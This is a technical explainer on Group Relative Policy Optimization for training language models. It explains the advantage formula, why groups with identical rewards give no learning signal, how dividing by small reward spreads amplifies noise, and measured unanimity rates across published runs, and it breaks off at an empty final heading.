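# When group-relative advantage estimation breaks down under low sample diversity

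## How GRPO scores sampled answers against each other

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models. It samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model so that answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it become less likely. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of current training on automatically checkable tasks. Judging the answers against each other saves computation, but it makes training depend on how their scores differ. If all the answers earn the same score, the model has no difference to learn from. If their scores are nearly the same, or differ for poor reasons, the update can move the model in a useless direction. Most published evidence on these failures comes from open models of 0.5 to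 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### From prompt to update

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for its own output instead of on examples to copy. For language models, the reward often comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Some tasks need only a program, called a verifier, that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer or runs unit tests on code. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives these as the standard cases of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many verifiers return a binary reward, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Others return a graded reward with many possible values, such as the fraction of tests the code passes.

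In each training step, the trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the current model writes G complete answers to each one. The answers differ because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to its own probabilities. A complete answer, or a complete sequence of actions where the model uses tools, is a rollout, and the G rollouts for one prompt are a group. G is usually 8 or 16. The verifier scores every rollout. GRPO then converts the scores in each group into advantages, the numbers that set how strongly the update makes a rollout more or less likely, and an optimizer changes the model's weights accordingly. The updated model writes the rollouts for the next batch. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that writing rollouts took the large majority of the time in a step, so a group takes about as long even when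 the model learns nothing from it.

Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less memory and computation. PPO computes advantages using a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward for a partly written answer. An answer whose reward exceeds the prediction gets a positive advantage. Shao and colleagues dropped this network because it is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to predict well at every token while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward. Verma adds that the average is also a fairer baseline, because all the rollouts in a group come from the same prompt, so comparing them cancels out the prompt's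 difficulty, which a value model would have to estimate and could get wrong.

The group average estimates the value of the prompt but not of the partial answers that follow it, so every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a confused digression, the update reinforces the digression too. Murphy calls the method statistically quite inefficient for this reason.

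The original experiment also differed from present practice in using a learned reward model, which returns a real number, so two rollouts seldom tie. It trained a model of 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 maths questions, with 64 rollouts for each question. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the same company released in January 2025, paired GRPO with maths and coding problems whose correct answers were known. With two possible scores and eight rollouts, ties are common.

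### The advantage formula and one worked group

For a rollout with reward r, the advantage is

A = (r − mean) / (σ + ε)

where the mean is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation of those rewards, and ε is a small constant. Subtracting the mean makes the score relative to the group. Dividing by σ puts every group on a common scale, so that a hard prompt with a low average reward can still produce an update of useful size. Researchers dispute whether the division does more good than harm, and one well-known variant leaves it out.

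If two of the eight rollouts in a group are correct and the reward is binary, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The correct rollouts are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two larger positive advantages balance the six smaller negative ones, so the total is zero, as it is in every group.

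For binary rewards with k correct rollouts, σ reduces to √(k(G − k)) / G, and the other cases follow quickly.

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | σ | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

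The rarer outcome in a group always gets the advantage of larger magnitude. How rare an outcome appears depends partly on chance, because the group mean is only a rough estimate of the solve rate p, the probability that the current model answers the prompt correctly. A prompt with p = 0.25 yields exactly two correct rollouts in about 31% of groups of eight. In other groups, the same correct answer might get +2.65 because it is the only correct one, or +1.29 because there are three.

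Software may give slightly smaller figures than these. Yamani, in *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, a chapter of an online course, uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G. With two correct answers out of eight, each correct answer then scores +1.62 and each incorrect one −0.54.

The original formula did not include the constant ε. Without it, a group with equal rewards produces zero divided by zero, so *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines the advantage only for groups with σ above zero. Adding ε makes the result zero. It also keeps the division numerically stable when σ is close to zero, which is the reason *PearlVLA* (2026), a paper on planning robot actions, gives for adding 0.000001. Verma's code uses the same value, and Yamani's uses a hundredth of it. In the worked group,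 an ε of 0.000001 changes the advantages by about two parts in a million. Many papers also use ε for the clip range, an unrelated and far larger number. *ReMaRL* (2026) distinguishes the two with a subscript.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

GRPO uses the advantage in an objective inherited from PPO. For each token in a rollout, the trainer divides the token's probability under the current model by its probability when the rollout was sampled. This ratio starts at 1 and changes as the weights change. The objective multiplies the ratio by the advantage, but clips the result so that moving the ratio beyond a narrow range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, brings no further gain. With that range, the objective stops increasing once a token's probability has risen by 20% if the advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if it is negative. Clipping does not apply when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction,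 so the update can still correct it. The original version of GRPO averages the result over the tokens in each rollout and then over the group.

Clipping limits how far the model moves on one batch, but it does not correct an advantage that has the wrong sign. When the trainer makes a single update per batch, as Shao and colleagues did, every ratio still equals 1, so clipping has no effect and a misleading advantage enters the update at full size. A single update is also the default in TRL, a widely used training library, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation.

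GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty from its objective to keep the model from overfitting to the reward. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from the start of training. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and put the penalty in the objective instead of the reward, which keeps it out of the advantage calculation. The penalty can therefore still change the weights when every advantage in a group is zero. Many current runs omit the penalty, and Hugging Face sets β to zero by default, citing several studies that found the term unnecessary.

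### Varied wording, varied answers, varied rewards

"Diversity" in a training run can refer to variation in the rollouts' wording, final answers or rewards. Rollouts that differ in wording can reach the same answer through different sentences or steps. Entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, relates most directly to wording. Only the rewards, which are the verifier's scores, enter the advantage formula.

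Yamani's example is the sum 2 + 2 × 6. Some rollouts end in 14, which is correct, and others in 16 or 10. The wrong answers come from different mistakes, but both earn 0 and receive the same advantage. If all eight rollouts are wrong, each with a different answer reached by a different route, the rewards are eight zeros, and GRPO computes the same advantages as it would for eight copies of a single wrong answer. The group then adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that it makes no difference how many of the rollouts were wrong.

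A group is unanimous if all its rewards are equal and mixed if they differ. A mixed group requires varied wording, since a consistent verifier gives identical texts identical scores, but varied wording is far from a guarantee of different rewards. More randomness in sampling helps only if it leads the verifier to score some rollouts differently, which for a binary reward means that some are right and others are wrong. Rollouts can also be nearly identical and still form a good comparison, as when two differ by one digit and earn 1 and 0. TRL logs average token entropy and the share of unanimous groups as separate metrics, although its documentation describes a unanimous group as showing "little diversity", which could lead readers to confuse equal rewards with similar text.

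### Three ways the comparison fails

When all the sampled answers in a group get the same reward, each answer's advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those rewards. This happens whether the model has mastered the prompt or cannot solve it at all.

When the rewards in a group differ only slightly, dividing by σ amplifies noise, because it removes the size of the gaps between rewards and keeps only their pattern. Suppose a graded verifier gives six rollouts 0.500 and the other two 0.501. The advantages are −0.58 and +1.73, the same as in the worked group, where the gap was between wrong and right answers. A purely binary reward can't produce a nonzero spread this small with eight rollouts, because the smallest σ above zero is 0.331. The problem requires a graded reward, or a binary one with small bonuses and penalties added.

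The remaining failure is a spurious update, which occurs when rewards within a group differ for reasons other than skill at the task. *DeepSeekMath*'s formula gives a rare success a large positive advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) treats this as useful in open-answer maths, where a rare correct answer corresponds to a rare line of reasoning, but identifies other cases in which correctness depends partly on something other than reasoning. A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question is one example. Extra reward terms can have a similar effect. In the agent training that *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes, a group in which every rollout passes the tests can still produce an update because the rollouts differ in length or in how they end. A developer may want shorter rollouts, but such an update carries no information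 about how to pass the tests.

All of these failures are more likely in narrow training, which is reinforcement learning on one type of task with a small or uniform set of prompts, such as extracting the fields of one kind of invoice or writing queries for a single database. Verma describes how a binary reward leaves fewer groups with both right and wrong answers, because the model comes to answer some prompts correctly every time while still failing the hardest ones every time. In a broad dataset, the model can start to solve harder prompts as easier ones stop producing mixed groups. Uniform prompts tend to have similar solve rates that rise together, so most groups in a batch can become all correct within a short stretch of training. At a solve rate of p = 0.95, all eight rollouts in a group are correct about two times in three.

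Training on a small prompt set repeats the same prompts, and *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* notes that repeated updates can lower entropy and make responses less varied. As the rollouts for a prompt become nearly identical, their graded rewards differ only in small or incidental ways, and dividing by the group's standard deviation σ enlarges those differences. Narrow training also tends to rely on one verifier, so a flaw that would distort only some of the groups in a mixed dataset can affect every group in the run.

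## Why unanimous groups stall learning, and how common they are

A unanimous group adds nothing to the reward-driven update, a group in which one rollout's reward differs from the rest adds something, and an evenly split group usually adds more. For binary rewards, Bay and Yearick found that the update for a prompt scales with σ, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

### The size of one prompt's update

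Training acts on a rollout through its score vector, the gradient of the rollout's log-probability with respect to the model's weights. A small step along this vector makes the rollout more likely, and a step against it makes the rollout less likely. GRPO multiplies each score vector sᵢ by the rollout's advantage Aᵢ and averages over the group, so the update for one prompt is

g = (1/G) Σ Aᵢsᵢ

In the worked group from the previous section, two of the eight rollouts were correct, with an advantage of +1.732 each, and six were wrong, with −0.577 each. The correct rollouts contribute 2 × 1.732 / 8 = 0.433 times their mean score vector, and the wrong ones contribute −6 × 0.577 / 8 = −0.433 times theirs. The group's σ is also 0.433.

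The match holds for any mixed group. With k correct rollouts, the group mean is k/G, so a correct rollout has the advantage (G − k)/(Gσ) and a wrong one has −k/(Gσ). Correct rollouts make up a fraction k/G of the group, which gives their mean score vector, s₊, a coefficient of k(G − k)/(G²σ). The mean score vector of the wrong rollouts, s₋, gets the same coefficient with a minus sign. Since σ² = k(G − k)/G² for binary rewards, the coefficient is σ²/σ, and the update becomes

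g = σ(s₊ − s₋)

This is the group-standard-deviation identity. The difference in brackets sets the direction of the update, toward the correct rollouts and away from the wrong ones. σ scales that difference and ranges from zero in a unanimous group to 0.5 in an even split.

A lone correct rollout has an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.00 for each correct rollout in an even split, yet its group has the smaller σ. The lone rollout has only an eighth of the weight in the average, while the four correct rollouts in the even split have half. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, reaches the same conclusion by summing the absolute advantages in a group, which is also proportional to σ.

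Bay and Yearick describe σ as the length of the update, which is exact only in their simplified model with one parameter per prompt. In a language model, the update's length also depends on the length of s₊ − s₋, so two prompts with equal σ can move the weights by different amounts. The derivation also covers only the first update on a fresh batch, before clipping matters, and leaves out the KL penalty. These qualifications matter little for a unanimous group, because its advantages are zero whatever the score vectors are.

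### How often a group is unanimous

The trainer samples each rollout separately from the same model, so each is correct with probability p regardless of the others. All G are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The unanimity rate is the sum:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Solve rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 32.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
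| 0.1 or 0.9 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With eight rollouts, more than half of the groups are unanimous once p falls below about 8% or rises above about 92%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the lower threshold for any group size, and puts the share of groups without a gradient at 85% at the worst point of training. The paper also considers whether rollouts that begin with the same words are independent. On its coding problems, answers of about 400 tokens diverged within the first 10 to 20 tokens. The formula doesn't require this early divergence, because rollouts drawn separately are independent even when they start alike.

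### What a larger group can and cannot do

A group that is all correct or all wrong becomes mixed if the next rollout has the opposite result. This can happen for any p strictly between 0 and 1, so each extra rollout lowers the unanimity rate, as *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) proves. At p = 0 or p = 1, every rollout has the same result, so no group size produces a mixed group.

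Bay and Yearick turn this into a rule for choosing G. As a group grows, the fraction of correct rollouts settles near p and σ settles near √(p(1 − p)), which sets the size of the update in a very large group. Smaller groups fall short of it on average, partly because some of them are unanimous. A second-order approximation puts the relative shortfall at 1/(8Gp(1 − p)). To keep the shortfall below a fraction ε, the group needs

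G ≥ 1/(8εp(1 − p))

With a tolerated shortfall of 5%, this gives 10 rollouts for a prompt with p = 0.5 and 53 for one with p = 0.05. The approximation undercounts unanimous groups when p is near 0 or 1, so Bay and Yearick also computed the exact sizes. The table shows the exact sizes first, with the rule's results in parentheses.

| Solve rate p | 90% of the large-group update | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
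| 0.5 | 7 (5) | 11 (10) | 51 (50) |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 (6) | 14 (12) | 61 (60) |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 (14) | 36 (28) | 144 (139) |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 (26) | 69 (53) | 273 (263) |

The usual group of eight produces 93% of the large-group update at p = 0.5 and 54% at p = 0.05. Using the same G for the whole dataset therefore gives medium prompts more rollouts than they need and very hard and very easy prompts too few.

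The group-size law describes a single group, so it doesn't determine how to divide a fixed number of rollouts among prompts. Raising G from 8 to 69 for a prompt with p = 0.05 takes almost nine times as many rollouts and makes the expected update about 1.8 times as large. The same rollouts could cover eight more prompts. Koyluoglu tested this trade-off by training Qwen3-1.7B on competition maths with 128 rollouts per step. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 37.5% to 40.9% with 32 prompts and four rollouts each, and to 41.6% with four prompts and 32 rollouts each. The larger groups scored higher, but only by 0.7 percentage points, with two runs per setting.

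### Why the average solve rate misleads

Suppose a dataset has two prompts, one with p = 0.05 and one with p = 0.95. Applying the formula to their average solve rate of 0.5 gives a unanimity rate of 0.8% at G = 8. The actual rate is 66%, because each prompt has a rate of 66%.

The same error occurs in any dataset whose prompts differ in difficulty. The unanimity rate is a convex function of the solve rate p, high at both ends and low in the middle. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function evaluated at the average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that the true unanimity rate over a set of prompts is never below the rate computed from their average solve rate. The gap grows with the spread in difficulty.

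The share of unanimous groups can be far higher than the average success rate suggests. In Koyluoglu's runs, 39% of the model's answers to randomly drawn prompts were correct. If every prompt had p = 0.39, about 2% of groups of eight would be unanimous, but the measured share was 48%. Before training, the model had failed 34.3% of the prompts in all eight attempts and solved 17.1% in all eight, so p was at or near 0 or 1 for about half of the dataset. This also explains why larger groups helped so little. The unanimous share was 62% with four rollouts per prompt, 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32, so each doubling of the group size removed only about a fifth of the unanimous groups.

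Nie and colleagues report a similar gap for Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. At the start of training with G = 2, they estimated p as 0 for 57.5% of prompts and as 1 for 22.5%. The average estimate was 0.325, which implies a unanimity rate of 56%, but averaging the formula over the prompts gave 90%. The higher figure is probably an overestimate. The published numbers fit together only if every remaining prompt had an estimate of 0.5, which is what two rollouts per prompt would produce. In that case, 80% of the groups were unanimous, which is still far above 56%, and the formula gave 90% because it is convex and the estimates were rough.

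### Measured rates

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with solve rates from 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B. It predicts that 44% of groups are unanimous at G = 8 and 17% at G = 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, but this mainly checks the arithmetic, since both figures rest on the same attempts. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%. Bay and Yearick count this 11.2% as unanimous at every group size, but some of these prompts would eventually produce a mixed group, since a model with a solve rate of p = 0.01 on a prompt still fails 64 times in a row about half the time.

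Big-Math's figures come from one fixed model, while others come from training logs. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a standard GRPO run on the MATH dataset with G = 8. Of its 16,882 training steps, 9,922 (58.8%) had zero reward spread. In those steps, the model generated more than 46 million tokens, and only the KL penalty acted on the weights. The 58.8% is a share of steps, so it equals the share of unanimous groups only if each step held a single group.

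Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four over 200 steps in one run on GSM8K. Of these, 69.25% were unanimous, with 54.75% all wrong and 14.5% all correct. Ellison and colleagues recorded the share of unanimous groups in ordinary GRPO runs with two model sizes on maths problems and logic puzzles, averaged over three runs each.

| Source | Model and data | G | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.1-8B, Big-Math, no training | 8 | 44% |
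| Koyluoglu | Qwen3-1.7B, competition maths | 8 | 48% |
| Ellison and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 8 | 54% |
| Ellison and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, maths | 8 | 47% |
| Ellison and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, logic puzzles | 8 | 63% |
| Ellison and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, logic puzzles | 8 | 57% |
| Yu and colleagues | MATH | 8 | 59% of steps |
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 4 | 69% |

At the common group size of eight, roughly half of the rollouts in these runs provided no reward signal. In a batch of eight prompts, about four contributed to the update, which makes each update smaller and noisier. The share of unanimous groups depends on how well the model and data are matched. On both of Ellison and colleagues' datasets, the larger model had fewer unanimous groups, presumably because it could sometimes solve prompts that the smaller one always failed.

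The GSM8K figure calls for more caution than the others because many of the all-wrong groups may have contained answers that were cut off, not bad arithmetic. Training capped answers at 256 tokens. The untrained model scored only 25.5% on the full test, but 81.4% on 200 of the questions when Nie and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens. The same doubt applies to the paper's most dramatic result, in which training brought accuracy to 28.4% with G = 4 and 81.7% with G = 8. A lower unanimity rate would contribute to that difference, but the G = 8 runs also used a different length cap and different batch settings, and their final score is about the same as the untrained model's score with the 512-token limit.

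### Why the rate can rise during training

As the model improves on a prompt, the prompt's unanimity rate falls until the success rate p reaches 0.5, then rises. The overall rate follows the same pattern in a narrow dataset where the prompts all start out hard and the model improves on them at a similar pace. A broad dataset contains prompts at every stage, so its average rate rises when the model masters medium prompts faster than it begins to solve hard ones.

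In Yu and colleagues' log, the share of steps without reward spread rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% at the end. Bay and Yearick found a steeper rise in a simulation of 6,000 prompts that started from the Big-Math solve rates. The unanimous share climbed toward 100%, and the formula matched it almost perfectly (R² = 0.999). But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so learning one prompt could not affect the others. A real model shares its weights across prompts, so its unanimous share may change differently.

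In Koyluoglu's runs, by contrast, the share of unanimous groups stayed near 48% over 1,000 steps, with eight prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. The runs drew 8,000 prompts from a set of 37,970, so most prompts never came up, and accuracy on held-out problems rose only about three points. With so little improvement, few prompts went from mixed results to all-correct ones.

Narrow training is the opposite case. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run on 30 prompts meant to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. With eight prompts per step, each prompt came up about 80 times. The run showed no learning, and GRPO improved the model only after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000 prompts. They attribute this to the model soon handling prompts correctly in all eight rollouts, which left a few remaining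 prompts to dominate the update. They did not report the share of unanimous groups, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) did examine the groups, for a model trained to operate phone apps. Before training, the groups varied widely in average reward and spread. Afterwards, groups with little spread dominated, and they were most concentrated where the average reward was close to 1.

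### Mastered prompts and unsolved prompts

The Advantage Collapse Rate, a metric from *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), tracks groups in which every response receives the same reward. It does not by itself distinguish prompts the model has mastered from those it has not solved.

Unanimity on a mastered prompt wastes computation but is otherwise mostly harmless, because the model already answers correctly. If its performance slips and the prompt is still in the dataset, a group will eventually contain a wrong rollout. If the other seven rollouts are correct, GRPO gives the wrong one an advantage of −2.65, and the update pushes the model away from the new mistake.

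However, whether a model has mastered a problem is only an estimate. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each only on maths problems it had solved in all eight of eight attempts. Standard GRPO raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for a 4-billion-parameter one. The second gain is too large to dismiss, and one likely reason for it is that the filter let through problems the model still sometimes failed. A problem that the model solves with probability p = 0.9 passes the filter 43% of the time.

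Removing unanimous groups does not guarantee a better model. Koyluoglu compared random sampling with a method that picks prompts likely to give mixed groups, using ten combinations of batch size and group size. The method removed between 55% and 96% of the unanimous groups, but the share it removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. Ten combinations are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but they do show that a lower unanimity rate is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

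The harmful unanimous groups are those on prompts the model never solves, where it has the most to learn but gets no guidance from the reward. GRPO can make correct rollouts more likely only after some have appeared. Verma describes a first attempt at reinforcement learning in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps, because the task was far beyond the base model and every rollout in every group was wrong. If p is small but positive, correct rollouts can appear, but they may take a long time to do so. At p = 0.001, only about one in 125 groups of eight contains a correct rollout.

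Some of these prompts become solvable as the model learns from others. Koyluoglu cites a run with a search agent, a model that looks up information to answer questions, in which about 20% of the queries went from unanimous to mixed during training. The starting solve rate is a poor predictor of which prompts will change. Ellison and colleagues briefly trained a copy of Qwen3-1.7B on 512 maths problems, then looked for prompts whose solve rate had risen from near zero into the range that produces mixed groups. Within the hardest third of the dataset, they compared the half that showed the most promising changes to the other half, which had the same average solve rate at the start. Full training on the promising half produced mixed groups 47.1% of the time and reached 40.1% accuracy, compared with 28.6% and 32.8% for the other half.

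All-wrong groups can also dominate a run that is working. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition maths because 70% of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. The model was improving steadily on the mixed groups in the remaining steps.

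## How near-identical rewards turn noise into full-size updates

A group with nearly equal rewards still produces an update, unlike a group whose rewards are all identical. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, can make that update as large as one from a group with both right and wrong answers. The small reward differences may come from chance or from a trait the developer barely cares about, such as a few extra words.

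### Why the problem needs graded rewards

Since σ is at least 0.331 in a mixed group of eight with binary rewards, dividing by it enlarges a reward's distance from the group mean by a factor of only two to three. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the largest factor at nearly 3 for groups of eight and at up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128. Li, Jiang and colleagues calculate in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) that the largest possible σ at G = 8 is only 1.51 times the smallest nonzero one. Division therefore changes the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most that factor.

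A graded reward has no such minimum, and neither does a binary reward with a small length penalty added.

### Eight wrong answers and a length penalty

Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt are wrong, and the developer subtracts 0.00001 from the reward for each token. Four answers have 500 tokens and earn −0.0050, and the other four have 520 tokens and earn −0.0052. The mean is −0.0051. Every reward is 0.0001 away from it, so σ is also 0.0001. The table compares the resulting advantages with those of a group that has four right and four wrong answers and no length penalty.

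| Group of eight | Advantages with ε = 0.000001 | With ε = 0.0001 | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four right, four wrong | ±1.00 | ±1.00 | ±0.5 |
| All wrong, 500 or 520 tokens | ±0.99 | ±0.50 | ±0.0001 |

Without division, the group that differs in correctness has 5,000 times the weight of the group that differs in length, roughly as the developer intended by choosing such a small penalty. Dividing with the smaller ε gives the two groups almost equal weight.

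The size of the penalty drops out of the calculation. If a fraction q of the group earns the higher of two rewards, and the rewards differ by d, then σ = d√(q(1 − q)). The same steps that gave the group-standard-deviation identity for binary rewards now give

g = √(q(1 − q)) (s_high − s_low)

where s_high and s_low are the mean score vectors of the rollouts with the higher and lower reward. The gap d has cancelled. *ViRA* (2026) proves the general rule that multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Making the penalty ten times smaller therefore does little. In the example, it lowers the advantages from ±0.99 to ±0.91, and only because of ε.

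The weights move only if the score vectors also differ, because equal score vectors, such as those from eight copies of the same text, cancel. Eight separate wrong attempts at a problem have different score vectors even if their lengths are close, so the update makes whatever the 500-token attempts have in common more likely, including their mistakes.

A single correct answer would nearly remove the effect. With one right rollout and seven wrong ones, σ rises to about 0.33, and the 20-token difference changes the advantage by only 0.0006. Small reward terms dominate mainly in groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, which made up roughly half of the groups at G = 8 in the runs described in the previous section. Adding a tiny length penalty to those runs would have caused many groups that contributed nothing to produce nearly full-size updates based on length.

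All-correct groups have the same problem. *ViRA* considers such a group in which one rollout receives an extra penalty. However small the penalty, that rollout's advantage is −√(G − 1) if ε is zero, or −3.32 for a group of 12. GRPO therefore discourages a correct answer with a trivial flaw more strongly than a wrong answer in an evenly split group, whose advantage is −1.

### The constant in the denominator

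How much protection ε gives depends on the software. It defaults to 0.000001 in two open training libraries, in NVIDIA's `nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo` module and ModelScope's `trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage` module. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained with TRL and used 0.0001. TRL divides by σ unless the developer switches this off, and Hugging Face cautions that without this division, the size of the update depends directly on the scale of the raw rewards.

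The smaller default hardly dampens real reward differences. Under the penalty in the example, a one-token difference between the two halves of the group gives advantages of ±0.83, compared with ±0.05 if ε were 0.0001. The larger constant shrinks the advantages here only because the penalty is so small. If the penalty were 100 times larger, a 20-token difference would again give ±0.99, even with that constant. ModelScope's library can also skip groups whose σ is below a threshold, but this is off by default. Other remedies set a variance floor or use one σ for the whole batch.

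Rounding can also create a difference between equal rewards and their mean. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so the average of several equal rewards may not match them exactly. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 eight times in sequence and dividing by eight gives a number about 0.0000000075 above the stored value of 0.1. Every reward is then below the mean by that amount, which is also the value of σ. Without ε, all eight rollouts would get an advantage of −1. With ε = 0.000001 the advantage is −0.007, and with the much smaller constant in Yamani's code it is about −0.43. Rewards of 0 and 1 avoid the problem because computers store and add them exactly. NVIDIA's code skips the division when σ is exactly zero, to prevent numerical instability, but ε is still necessary because rounding can make σ slightly positive.

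### Signal, noise and the weight of a group

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as the sum of a true value f and a random error with variance τ². If the errors are unrelated to the true values, then

σ² ≈ Var(f) + τ²

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives every group's advantages a variance of 1, whatever mix of signal and noise the rewards contain. Noise accounts for τ² / (Var(f) + τ²) of that variance. In the next table, the standard deviation of the noise stays at 0.01 while the signal shrinks.

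| Standard deviation of the signal | σ | Noise in the advantage, with division | Noise without division | Noise as a share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1005 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0141 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.01005 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 100% |

The last column is the same with or without division, because division scales signal and noise equally. Division does harm across the batch, where it gives a group that is almost all noise as much weight as an informative one. Without division, the noisy group would have small advantages, and groups with large reward differences would dominate the update.

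An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fits this account. The model was trained on open-ended writing and instruction tasks, with rewards from a second model trained on human preferences. Removing the division raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of a reference model, from 57.0% to 61.2%, and its creative writing score on another benchmark from 61.1 to 68.1. The division made little difference on maths problems with binary rewards. The formula predicts this contrast between the two kinds of reward, but the experiment did not measure the noise in the rewards, so the cause is an inference.

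A verifier is usually a deterministic program, so the same text always gets the same score and τ² is zero in that narrow sense. But its graded rewards can still differ for reasons that have little to do with the task. For example, a model may sample the same wrong solution twice, using 500 tokens once and 520 the next time. A length penalty captures that difference exactly, but the difference is still noise for the goal of solving the problem.

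### Advantages have a ceiling

No advantage in a group of G can exceed √(G − 1) in magnitude, even when the rewards are nearly identical. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*.

The proof takes a few lines. The advantages in a group sum to zero, and their squares sum to G, or to less when ε is positive. If one advantage is a, the other G − 1 must sum to −a. Their squares are smallest when they share this amount equally, which makes the sum of those squares at least a²/(G − 1). Therefore

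a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G

and so a² ≤ G − 1. The ceiling is 1 for two rollouts, 2.65 for eight and 3.87 for 16. A group reaches it when one reward differs from all the others and the others are equal, as with the lone correct answer among eight. Software that uses the sample standard deviation has a slightly lower ceiling, 2.47 at G = 8.

What does grow as σ shrinks is the sensitivity of the advantages to small changes in reward. Leaving out ε, a small change in one rollout's reward changes its advantage at the rate

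(1 − 1/G − A²/G) / σ

In an evenly split group of eight, A² is 1 and the rate is 0.75/σ, which comes to 1.5 when the group is split between right and wrong answers and 7,500 in the length example. If one of the 520-token answers had stopped at 500 tokens, its reward would have risen by 0.0002 and its advantage would have risen from −0.99 to +0.77. Adding 0.0002 to a wrong answer's reward in the right-and-wrong group would raise its advantage by 0.0003.

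*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves the same dependence for small disturbances of a whole group's rewards, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in the update that grows as 1/σ². As σ approaches zero, ever smaller chance differences in reward can determine the sign of an advantage, while its magnitude stays under the ceiling. The resulting updates are ordinary in size but poorly directed, so a developer watching for extreme advantages may not notice them.

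### Length penalties and collapsing answers

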